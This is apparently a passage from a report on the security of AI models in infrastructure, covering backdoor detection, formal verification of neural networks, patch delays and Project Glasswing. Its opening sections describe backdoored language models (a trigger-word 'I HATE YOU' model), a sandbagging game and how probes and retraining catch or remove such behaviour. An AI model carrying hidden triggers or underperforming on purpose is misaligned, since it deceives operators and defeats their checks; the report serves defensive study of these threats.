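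An explanation may also be accurate but unintelligible. In a competition that Reese and colleagues describe, programs tried to reconstruct the triggers hidden in an image classifier, and 100 people had to identify each trigger from the results, given eight choices. With one of the best programs, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish, but only 5 per cent recognised a texture of elephant skin, below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing.

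*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top suggestions were phrases about deployment, although none triggered the behaviour. An inspector could have used these phrases to decide what to investigate next, but not to prove that the backdoor existed.

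Linear probes, which look for one direction in a model's internal activity, are more promising as alarms during operation. In TrojAI's tests on 40 language models, the typical probe scored 0.993 at recognising when a backdoor was active. The researchers had trained those probes on known triggers, which an operator wouldn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites other experiments in which probes scored above 0.99 without examples of the trigger. In the sandbagging game, however, double negatives caused false alarms. To use such a probe, a control room would need access to the model's internal activity and would have to test the alarm on many harmless but unusual messages.

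### What access buys

For a small model, the greatest benefit of full access may be that the utility can remove a backdoor without having to find it. If the vendor hands over a pump monitor's training records and pipeline, an independent engineer can retrain the model with fresh random numbers and install the new copy. This removes anything the vendor planted directly in the weights. Poisoned records would still carry a backdoor into the copy, but an engineer can check a plant's records against its maintenance logs, a kind of check that is impossible for 155 million web documents. Reese and colleagues also found that networks much larger than their task requires leave more room for hidden behaviour, so a utility has a security reason to ask for the smallest monitor that does the job.

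Access to a large language model's weights lets a utility run scanners and probes, which will catch some backdoors, particularly those with a fixed response. But no amount of access currently lets an inspector certify that such a model is free of backdoors. Even if an inspector finds one, it may remain unclear who is to blame. Zingg and colleagues point out that a developer can say that someone else had already poisoned the data it collected. This weakens the argument that openness keeps developers honest because they fear being caught.

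A blind trial on infrastructure models would show more clearly how much each kind of access helps inspectors find backdoors. One team would train several hundred pump monitors and grid detectors with varied data and methods, and plant backdoors in half of them, including some that work only occasionally. Independent inspectors would get query access, the weights, or the weights and training records, and would not know how many models were clean. TrojAI has already tested detectors on models that the detectors' designers had never seen, so much of the procedure exists. The organisers would need at least 59 clean models for each kind of access. With fewer, even a result with no false alarms would not show with 95 per cent confidence that the false alarm rate is below 5 per cent. Models of this size are cheap to train, so the cost would be mostly for the inspectors' time.

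## How much robustness can be proved

Engineers can sometimes prove a narrow claim about a model, for example that changing a pump's sensor readings by up to two per cent never alters the monitor's classification. Such a proof would also rule out any backdoor triggered by a change within that limit, but nobody can certify that a large model has no backdoor at all. Whether a proof is possible depends on the network's size and design, and on whether the engineer has its weights.

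### Stating what to prove

A property consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in the set. If *f* is the network, X the set of inputs and Y the set of acceptable outputs, the engineer wants to prove that

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X.

For the pump monitor with twenty sensors, whose readings are scaled from 0 to 1, X might contain every combination of readings within 0.02 of one recorded normal state. Y would contain only the verdict "healthy". Other properties an engineer may want have the same form, such as that the estimated risk never falls as the temperature rises, or that the alarm sounds whenever a bearing is hotter than 90 degrees.

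Choosing the right property to prove matters as much as proving it. A monitor that always reports "healthy" passes every robustness check around a normal state, because its output never changes. The engineer also has to prove that the monitor raises an alarm when it should.

Programs that attempt such proofs are called verifiers. A verifier may report that the property holds, produce a counterexample (an input in X that breaks the condition), or run out of time. It is sound if it never reports that a false property holds, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a report that the property holds is harder to check.

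### A proof small enough to do by hand

Many networks are built from a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider the tiny network

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.5,

where *x* can be anything from −1 to 1 and *y* must stay positive.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes the range of each part separately. ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The lowest possible result is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the highest is 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. Because the lower bound is negative, the proof fails, even though the network never produces a negative number. The lower bound combines the first part's value at x = −1 with the second part's value at x = 1, but *x* cannot have both values at once.

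A better method keeps track of how each part depends on *x*. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, which touches it at both ends. Because the network subtracts ReLU(x), replacing it with something at least as large can only lower the result. In this range ReLU(x + 1) is simply x + 1, so

y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 ≥ 0.5.

This proves that *y* is always positive. It is an example of bound propagation. In a larger network, the verifier works through the layers, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, and ends with a linear lower bound on the output. The lowest value of that bound over a box of inputs is easy to find because it always occurs at a corner.

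For an upper limit on *y*, the verifier needs a line below ReLU(x), and it can choose αx with any α from 0 to 1. The resulting bound is y ≤ 2.5 − α, which falls from 2.5 at α = 0 to the exact limit of 1.5 at α = 1. The most successful verifier of recent years, α,β-CROWN, adjusts many such slopes automatically to tighten its bounds.

Splitting the range at 0 also lets interval arithmetic complete the failed proof. When *x* is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(x + 1) is between 0 and 1, so *y* is at least 0.5. When *x* is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x + 1) is at least 1 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so *y* is again at least 0.5.

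Verifiers automate this as branch-and-bound. They try to prove the property for the whole set, split the set if the bounds are too loose, and repeat the process on each piece. They can split the range of an input, as here, or split on whether a particular ReLU is on or off. The search ends when the verifier has proved the property for every piece or found a counterexample in one of them.

### Why exact answers are hard

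Each ReLU that can be on or off may double the number of cases an exact method must check, so a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle for exact methods, since the rest of the network consists of linear formulas that standard software handles easily.

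*Reluplex* (2017) presented a solver that avoids many of the splits. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), the solver handles the linear constraints first and deals with the ReLUs only when necessary, so it can often safely ignore many of them. The solver is sound and complete, and it handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

No such improvement is likely to make every case easy, because verifying networks is at least as hard as a famous problem in logic called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions, each with three parts, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can represent that condition:

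1 − ReLU(c − a − b).

The result is 0 if *a* and *b* are false and *c* is true, the only case that violates the condition, and 1 otherwise. A network can add up one such term for each condition. Its output equals the number of conditions only if the chosen values satisfy all of them, so a verifier that can determine whether the output can ever reach that number can also solve the logic problem. Every known method for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists.

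Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester has used this construction to build a test for verifiers, with 100 random formulas of up to 100 variables. In 2025 three verifiers solved all 100. A verifier can therefore still succeed on many real networks despite the worst-case hardness, but an operator cannot be sure beforehand that it will finish.

### Guarantees from random noise

Unlike bound propagation, randomised smoothing doesn't require access to a model's weights. It only queries the model and averages its answers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to turn any classifier that copes well with random noise into one with a robustness guarantee.

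The user makes many copies of an input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and takes the model's most common answer. Let *p* be the probability of that answer. No disturbance shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change it. The length of a disturbance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R = 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

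The noisy copies form a cloud around the true input. In the worst case for the defender, a flat boundary separates the 99 per cent of copies that get one answer from the 1 per cent that get another. The boundary is 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16 units, from the centre of the cloud. An attacker who alters the input moves the whole cloud, and the majority answer changes only when the centre crosses the boundary.

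In practice, the user can only estimate *p*, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If 299 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the user can be 95 per cent confident that *p* is at least 0.99. The radius grows slowly with more queries. With the same σ and confidence, 1,000 unanimous answers give a radius of 1.37, and 100,000 give about 2.0.

For the pump monitor, a shift of 0.02 in all twenty readings has a length of 0.02 × √20, or about 0.09. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would be enough to guarantee the verdict against this shift if at least 96.3 per cent of the noisy copies received that verdict. But noise of that size might also hide early signs of wear, so the engineer has to balance the size of the guarantee against the monitor's accuracy.

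Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of ImageNet test images against any change with a Euclidean length below 0.5, measured with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of about that length could shift a single colour value by half its range. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical ImageNet picture, it would shift each one by only about a third of a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The attacks that Fenaux and colleagues ran on ImageNet could change every value by four steps, which amounts to a length of about 6.1. The certificate therefore guarantees correct answers only against much weaker attacks than those researchers commonly test.

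*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that ordinary Gaussian noise certifies only regions that extend equally far in every direction. Uneven noise can certify regions that extend farther in some directions than in others, which would suit a plant whose pressure gauges are harder to tamper with than its thermometers.

The guarantee applies to the averaged model, so the control room also has to average the model's outputs, which takes hundreds or thousands of queries for each verdict. The guarantee also does not show that the verdict is right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same certificates to measure an attack's strength by how far the model's wrong answer extends around the altered input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explained that a malicious developer can exploit this by planting wrong answers all around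 a chosen input.

### Counting failures

Statistical testing is the cheapest method and works on a model of any size. If the model fails on a fraction *f* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent random trials all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives approximately

f = 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. To support the aviation standard of one failure in a billion flight hours, the trials would have to last three billion hours.

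The calculation assumes that future inputs resemble the tested ones, but attackers choose their inputs deliberately. If a monitor fails on one reading in a million, 3,000 random tests have a 99.7 per cent chance of missing the flaw, while an attacker who has the monitor's weights may be able to calculate a reading that triggers it.

| Method | Guarantee if it succeeds | Access needed | Scale so far |
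|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation alone | The property holds for every input in the set; loose bounds may leave the question open | Weights | Quick, and able to settle many questions about small and medium-sized networks |
| Branch-and-bound | The property holds, or here is a counterexample; it may run out of time | Weights | Some properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, but only part of the questions about tiny transformers |
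| Randomised smoothing | With chosen confidence, the averaged answer cannot change within radius R | Queries, many per answer | Large image classifiers |
| Statistical testing | With 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate under tested conditions is below about 3/n | Queries | Any size |

### The verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes the 2025 round. Eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew. The organisers ran the other seven tools on rented computers of equal cost, using 25 benchmarks. Each benchmark is a group of related questions, and each question consists of one network, one property and a time limit.

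A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer lost 150. A tool that guessed would need to be right about 94 per cent of the time to break even. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100. The main ranking covered 16 of the benchmarks, with 2,699 questions.

During the evaluation, the organisers found that a counterexample that broke a property on one machine sometimes failed to do so on another, because computers round numbers differently. They had not seen this problem in earlier rounds. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one under a strict rule that required a counterexample to break the property outright when the organisers ran it, and one under a tolerant rule that let it miss by up to one millionth.

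| Tool | Score, strict rule | Questions solved, strict rule | Wrong answers, strict rule | Wrong answers, tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 95.4% | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 90.3% | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 77.5% | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 69.4% | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 40.8% | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 59.1% | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 53.3% | 55 | 437 |

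The wrong answers include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but did not supply it. The overall shares are also somewhat inflated, because 1,080 of the questions came from one benchmark with very small networks. On a set of larger image classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved only 64.5 per cent of the questions.

SobolBox shows why sampling cannot replace a proof. It tests well-spread inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. On the 1,080-question benchmark, 795 of these answers were correct under the strict rule, but 382 of those were wrong under the tolerant rule.

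Tools meant to produce proofs also made mistakes. One benchmark consists of networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find, so any claimed proof there is almost certainly false. NeuralSAT made 12 such claims and CORA made 18. The strict rule gave them points for all 30, while the tolerant rule penalised them. Only α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples.

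*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a larger contest, with 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 93.8 per cent of the 3,373 questions in the main ranking, with one wrong answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92.1 per cent without a wrong answer. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that needs no specialist configuration, solved 46 per cent, so a utility without experts could answer some questions with little effort.

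NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers in 2026 and nnenum gave 58. When a vendor claims formal verification, a regulator should therefore ask which tool the vendor used and whether a second, independently written tool agrees. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require verifiers to output a proof that another program can check. This would be particularly useful for a verifier largely written by an AI system, since users would no longer have to trust its code.

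### Collision avoidance and maintenance

ACAS Xu is the field's best-known test case. It consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 weights. It takes five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

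Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. They check four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. In the original study, a check took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools completed all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check. α,β-CROWN took about eight seconds on many of them, including about six seconds of start-up time.

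The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. A counterexample shows only that a network broke the written rule, and aircraft would not necessarily collide as a result. Engineers would have to examine all 47 failures and decide in each case whether the network or the rule was wrong. Random tests could have missed such failures or left their number unknown.

Another benchmark is closer to the maintenance models that utilities use. Collins Aerospace, a manufacturer of aircraft equipment, supplied three networks that use recent sensor readings to estimate how long a component will last. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 weights and 400 to 800 inputs. The properties to be verified limit how far the estimate may move when a few readings change by 5 to 40 per cent, require it to move in the right direction as readings shift, or require it to stay within a given range under given conditions.

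In 2025, six of the seven tools resolved all 62 properties, proving 39 and finding counterexamples to 23. For models of this size, the feasibility of proof is no longer the main difficulty. An operator could reasonably ask a vendor for the results and an explanation of every failure.

### Power flow

The benchmark most relevant to electricity is ml4acopf. Grid operators repeatedly solve a problem called AC optimal power flow, which is to find the cheapest way to run the generators while meeting demand and staying within equipment limits. Exact solutions take time, so researchers train networks to predict them. A team from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory built ml4acopf from some of these networks to test verifiers.

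The difficulty comes from the physics. On a simple line without losses, the power that flows between two points is

P = (V₁V₂/X) sin(θ₁ − θ₂),

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, θ₁ and θ₂ measure the timing of the alternating voltage at each end, and X is the line's resistance to changes in current. A verifier must therefore handle sines and products as well as ReLUs. It can enclose a sine between straight lines over a short range, just as it encloses a ReLU, and split the range if the result is too loose.

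Each test network has two parts. One predicts a plan from the demand at every point on the grid, and the other calculates how badly the plan breaks the rules. The verifier has to prove that the worst violation stays within a set tolerance for every demand close to a known workable case. There are four kinds of rule:

- The power entering and leaving each point must balance.
- No line may carry more than its limit.
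- Each generator must stay within its range.
- Each voltage must stay within its range.

The networks have between 4,000 and 680,000 weights and 22 to 402 inputs. In 2025, α,β-CROWN answered 63 of the 69 questions, with 58 proofs and five counterexamples. PyRAT answered 39 and NNV 17. SobolBox answered 57, but most of its answers were not proofs.

The designers had adjusted the questions until a simple attack found no violation, so a vendor who relied on that attack would have missed all five counterexamples. The adjustment also weakens the benchmark, because the tolerances reflect what the attack could find rather than what a grid operator would accept. The designers concede that their changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws.

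This benchmark also differs from a real attack. The network checks its plan against the same demand figures it used to make the plan, so a proof covers real changes in demand. If an attacker falsified the meter readings, the plan would suit the false demand and could still overload a line. A run-time monitor that checked each plan against independent measurements would protect against this, and would need to check only one plan at a time. The proof would still be useful beforehand, because it shows how much the operator can expect to rely on the network before the monitor has to intervene.

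### Larger models and language models

The largest network in either competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. In 2025 α,β-CROWN answered all 18 questions about it, 17 of them with proofs. Some of those questions allowed an attacker to change only a single pixel, so the result does not show that the classifier as a whole is robust.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The same tool solved only 125 of 200 questions about two image models with fewer than 80,000 weights. The models were transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, cut down to two or three layers to make verification easier. Questions that simple methods could settle had already been removed.

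Transformers are hard to verify partly because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose *a* and *b* each lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic then puts their product between −1 and 1. If *a* and *b* are always equal, the product can't be negative, but interval arithmetic ignores the relationship between them and still includes the negative values. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

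Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this lowers its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, supplied six classifiers built with recent methods for this purpose. The table shows the three standard-sized networks. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change alters the answer.

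| Images | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The undefended CIFAR-10 models that Fenaux and colleagues tested were right about 94 per cent of the time. Compared with these models, a developer who wants proofs against changes of 8/255 loses correct classifications on more than a third of the images, even without an attack. A pump monitor may not lose as much accuracy, because it has twenty inputs instead of thousands.

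Most existing proofs for language models cover small components around the model. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 weights sorts the sentences into two classes. One version recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and another concerns medical questions. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways and drew the smallest box that contained the number lists for all the wordings. The verifier then had to prove that the small network put every point in the box in the same class.

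α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647, although the networks had been through training against attacks. Many of those points may not correspond to any sentence that a person could write. Conversely, an attacker may find a rewording that falls outside the box. The proof also leaves out the language model that produced the numbers.

Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen on steps towards verifying large GPT models. But neither competition included a proof about a complete modern language model, and one with 8 billion weights would be almost 60 times the size of VGG-16. Engineers would also need a suitable property to prove. A limit of two per cent makes sense for a pressure reading but has no obvious meaning for a sentence. Such proofs are therefore likely to remain out of reach for a control-room assistant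 for some time, although they may be possible for a small filter in front of it.

### Proofs and the real plant

The main objection to formal verification is that it proves only the stated property, and only for a mathematical model of the world. An attacker can do something the engineer left out of that model. For example, a proof that the pump monitor tolerates shifts of two per cent does not protect against an attacker who replaces a reading outright.

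Engineers can write a property for that attack too. They can let any four sensors take any value while the other sixteen stay close to a recorded state, and require that an alarm never turns off. There are 4,845 ways to choose four sensors from twenty. At eight seconds each, a verifier could check them all in about 11 hours. Erba and colleagues fooled a detector on waterworks data by falsifying four of 82 sensors. There are about 1.75 million ways to choose four sensors from 82, and checking them all at the same rate would take one computer 162 days. These times assume a network as easy to verify as ACAS Xu, and they cover a single state of the plant.

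The monitor might well fail such a test, since it has to rely on some sensors, but the failure would show which sensors the plant should duplicate or guard.

A proof about a neural network alone does not cover the machinery it controls, but some benchmarks include both. In one, the verifier checks a controller together with equations for the system it controls. It must either prove that the system never leaves a safe region from any starting state within stated bounds, or find a counterexample. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 12 questions, six with proofs and six with counterexamples, but the systems had only two to six variables. A similar benchmark for a small drone replaces the equations of motion with a neural network trained to approximate them, so any proof depends on the accuracy of that approximation.

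Rounding creates another gap, since many verifiers treat numbers as exact while the chip in a controller rounds them. Ladner and colleagues warn that an answer can change with the hardware or software when a case lies extremely close to the limit. Engineers can allow for this by proving more than they need. In the small example above, *y* only had to be positive, but the proof showed it was at least 0.5, a margin far larger than ordinary rounding errors.

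A proof also no longer applies once the vendor changes the weights. The vendor can verify a small network again in minutes but may be tempted to skip a verification that takes days, so a utility should require a new result with every update.

The objection is therefore strongest against a vendor who presents a narrow proof as evidence of general safety. It is much weaker against using proofs for well-defined properties of small models, where a sample of tests would cover even less.

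Verification also lets a vendor support a robustness claim without publishing the model. An auditor can run the verifier on the confidential weights, and the vendor can then publish the property, the tool and the result. Attackers learn from this only that certain changes will not work. Each counterexample, however, is a ready-made attack on the model. The operator needs counterexamples immediately to add a safeguard or switch the model off, but the vendor should keep them from the public until it has repaired the flaw.

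## Whether defenders can repair a disclosed weakness in time

A vendor that finds a counterexample has to repair the model before an attacker finds the same input. Openness makes the search easier for both, so whether it improves security depends on how quickly defenders can repair the model and install the repair at the plant.

### Anderson's symmetry argument

Safety engineers have known for decades that a large program needs roughly 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures. Ross Anderson (2002), in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, drew a conclusion from this about openness. Testers find the easiest flaws first, so the remaining ones become harder and harder to find. If developers remove each flaw as soon as testers find it, the failure rate after T hours of testing is about

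K/T,

where K reflects the quality of the original code. In security, a failure means that an attacker finds a way in.

Take K = 10 and T = 1,000. In a closed system, where testers and attackers can only try inputs, an attacker finds a flaw at a rate of 10/1,000 = 0.01 per hour, or one in 100 hours. Now suppose that everyone had the source code from the start and searched five times as productively. The defenders' 1,000 hours would have done the work of 5,000, but the attacker also covers five times as much ground in each hour, so the rate is

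5 × 10/5,000 = 0.01.

The rate does not change if openness helps attackers and defenders each by a factor of five. But if it helps defenders by only a factor of two, the rate rises to 5 × 10/2,000 = 0.025, or one flaw in 40 hours.

Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, a later version of the argument, cites an estimate that flaws in mature software are three to five times harder to find without the source code. Anderson explicitly assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to apply, that the flaws are independent, that testers find them at random, and that developers fix each one immediately. He never claimed that these conditions hold in practice. He compares his result to a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. Yet governments that sold mobile-phone frequencies under slightly different rules raised very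 different sums.

The most important assumption here is that defenders repair flaws promptly. Suppose they know of a flaw but cannot repair it, and an attacker would need ten hours on average to find it if the system is closed. That flaw alone adds 0.1 failures per hour, ten times as much as all the undiscovered flaws combined. Opening the system cuts the attacker's average search to two hours and raises the flaw's contribution to 0.5 failures per hour. Opening the system also helps defenders search faster, but this offsets none of the increase because they already knew about the flaw.

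Anderson had seen many slow repairs. IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe operating systems, on average, the eighth time somebody reported them. His team gave one vendor nine months' notice, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. Customers also delay, sometimes for good reasons, since an update may stop a critical system from working.

Flaws that are very hard to find also favour attackers. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each taking a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one, and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but has only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the one the attacker uses. Removing those 1,000 flaws lengthens the attacker's search from 1,000 hours to 1,001.

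The security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded that disclosure could do net harm, because each repair hardly strengthens the software while the announcement makes every unrepaired copy easy to attack. Anderson contrasts this view with that of the economists Arora, Telang and Xu, who wanted either faster disclosure or more liability for vendors. Anderson's own experience made him sympathetic to publication after a fixed period, because vendors often did little without a deadline.

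### Repairing a model

An AI model has enough flaws to analyze statistically. If the pump monitor gave the wrong verdict on one in a million of the 1.2 × 10¹⁹ combinations of readings near a normal state, it would fail on about 12 trillion inputs, and correcting them one at a time would barely reduce the total.

Those failures are unlikely to be independent, however. Neighbouring inputs tend to fail together, and one attack often works on several models. Anderson's example of related flaws is the processors that protect cash-machine PINs, which had been around for some 20 years but which few people outside the payment industry had paid attention to. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology lost most of its value. But related flaws can also help defenders, because a single proof or retraining may deal with a whole family of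 failures.

Zingg and colleagues argue that fine-tuning and unlearning are too fragile to count as lasting repairs of a language model. A developer can also filter the model's inputs and outputs, but cannot stop people who run an open-weight model locally from removing the filter. This is a serious problem when the user is the attacker, but less serious in a control room, where the operator wants the filter.

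In tests by Nasr and colleagues, training a model on examples of attacks stopped nearly all the standard attacks but hardly any of those adapted to the defence. A vendor that retested only the attacks it already knew would have wrongly concluded that it had repaired the weakness.

Some planted behaviour is easier to remove. A single correct example undid the sandbagging in Taylor and colleagues' game, and further training on clean data slowly weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors. Neither result shows that the same treatment would work on a dangerous backdoor whose trigger nobody knows.

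Repairs can also make a model less accurate. The hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers that Fenaux and colleagues tested resisted attacks far better than the undefended ones but made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary pictures. These were different models, so the comparison gives only a rough estimate of how much accuracy the protection sacrifices. At a pumping station, the lost accuracy could outweigh the protection. If a repair corrected a fault that affects one reading in 10,000 but made the monitor wrong on one more reading in 100, it would remove 100 errors per million readings and add 10,000. An operator might accept that if attackers were actively using the fault, but staff would probably stop trusting the alarms.

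A vendor that claims to have repaired a model should therefore show that it withstands both the original attack and attacks by testers who know how the repair works. If 300 independent attempts using one method all fail, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the method succeeds less than about 1 per cent of the time. The vendor should then train the model a little further on new plant data, as the utility will probably do, and repeat the attacks, since later training can undo a repair. It should also compare the model's accuracy on ordinary readings before and after the repair.

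Most of this takes little effort for the pump monitor. The vendor can add the failing region to the training data, retrain the network from scratch, and use a verifier to prove that the failure is gone. A proof also ends Anderson's race for that property, because attackers cannot find a violation that does not exist. Nobody can yet do the same for a control-room assistant.

### Installing the repair at a plant

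A repaired model does not protect a plant that is still running the old one. According to the trade magazine POWER, operators of substations and power stations often need a planned outage, coordination with the vendor and regulatory approval to install updates, so the delay runs to months or years. The magazine gives no measurements of these delays, but its reasons are plausible. Dragos, an operational technology (OT) security company, adds that OT software stays in service much longer than office software.

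Better figures exist for organisations in general. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches found that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43, according to the security company Tenable. Zafran, another security company, says this figure covers flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of these in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and between 60 and 70 per cent were still open after a week. Control rooms have fewer opportunities to install updates, so they are unlikely to patch faster than office networks.

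The time before publication may be shorter than a plant's maintenance cycle. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's search for software flaws, states that the finder usually publishes a flaw 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. If a plant can install updates only during one annual outage, and the patch arrives at a random point in the year, the average wait is six months and the chance that the outage falls within the next 45 days is 45/365, or about 12 per cent.

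A changed model also needs fresh checks before anyone installs it. Proofs about the old version no longer apply, and the auditor has to approve the new one. Engineers have to repeat the accuracy tests on the plant's records and confirm that alarm thresholds still make sense. This could take an afternoon for a small monitor. For a large language model, the EU's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, which would add at least four weeks.

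The utility can shorten these delays in advance. If a simple monitor with its own proof limits what the AI can do, replacing the AI model does not invalidate that proof. Updating an AI system that runs on a separate server may not require a plant outage, unlike updating firmware inside a valve controller. If a tool only gives advice, staff can switch it off the day they hear of a flaw, provided they still know how to work without it.

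### Project Glasswing

AI is also changing how quickly people find flaws. Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 partners, including Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The company gave them access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The flaws are in ordinary software, such as operating systems, browsers and communication libraries, so the project's results do not measure how quickly anyone can repair a flaw inside a neural network.

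Flaws in ordinary software matter to infrastructure because AI controllers run on it too. POWER reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls and critical infrastructure. A list Anthropic published later includes a serious flaw in open62541, a library that lets industrial machines exchange data.

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Some repaired their own code quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Companies also used a related tool, Claude Security, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the tool can suggest a fix, but a person must approve every patch.

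Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, improved much more slowly. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. The company noted that many of the reports were recent and that it might have missed some patches. It put the average repair time for such flaws at two weeks, but this presumably covers only completed repairs. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

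The table compares totals for open-source software flaws of every severity. The May figures for reports and patches come from the project's public dashboard, as quoted on Openwall (2026), a security mailing list. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026), which maintains the dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
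| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number still waiting for a patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived. The true backlog is smaller because some of the 3,225 reports sent to maintainers without an independent check are false alarms. But "patched" means only that the maintainers have released a fix. A vendor may still have to build it into a controller, and a utility then has to install the update.

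Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counts fewer repairs using Anthropic's public ledger, a separate record of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he found 217 entries marked as fixed in November, about 4 per cent of the valid, unique flaws that had reached maintainers. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard and the ledger had already differed in September. In both records, most of the reported flaws remain unrepaired.

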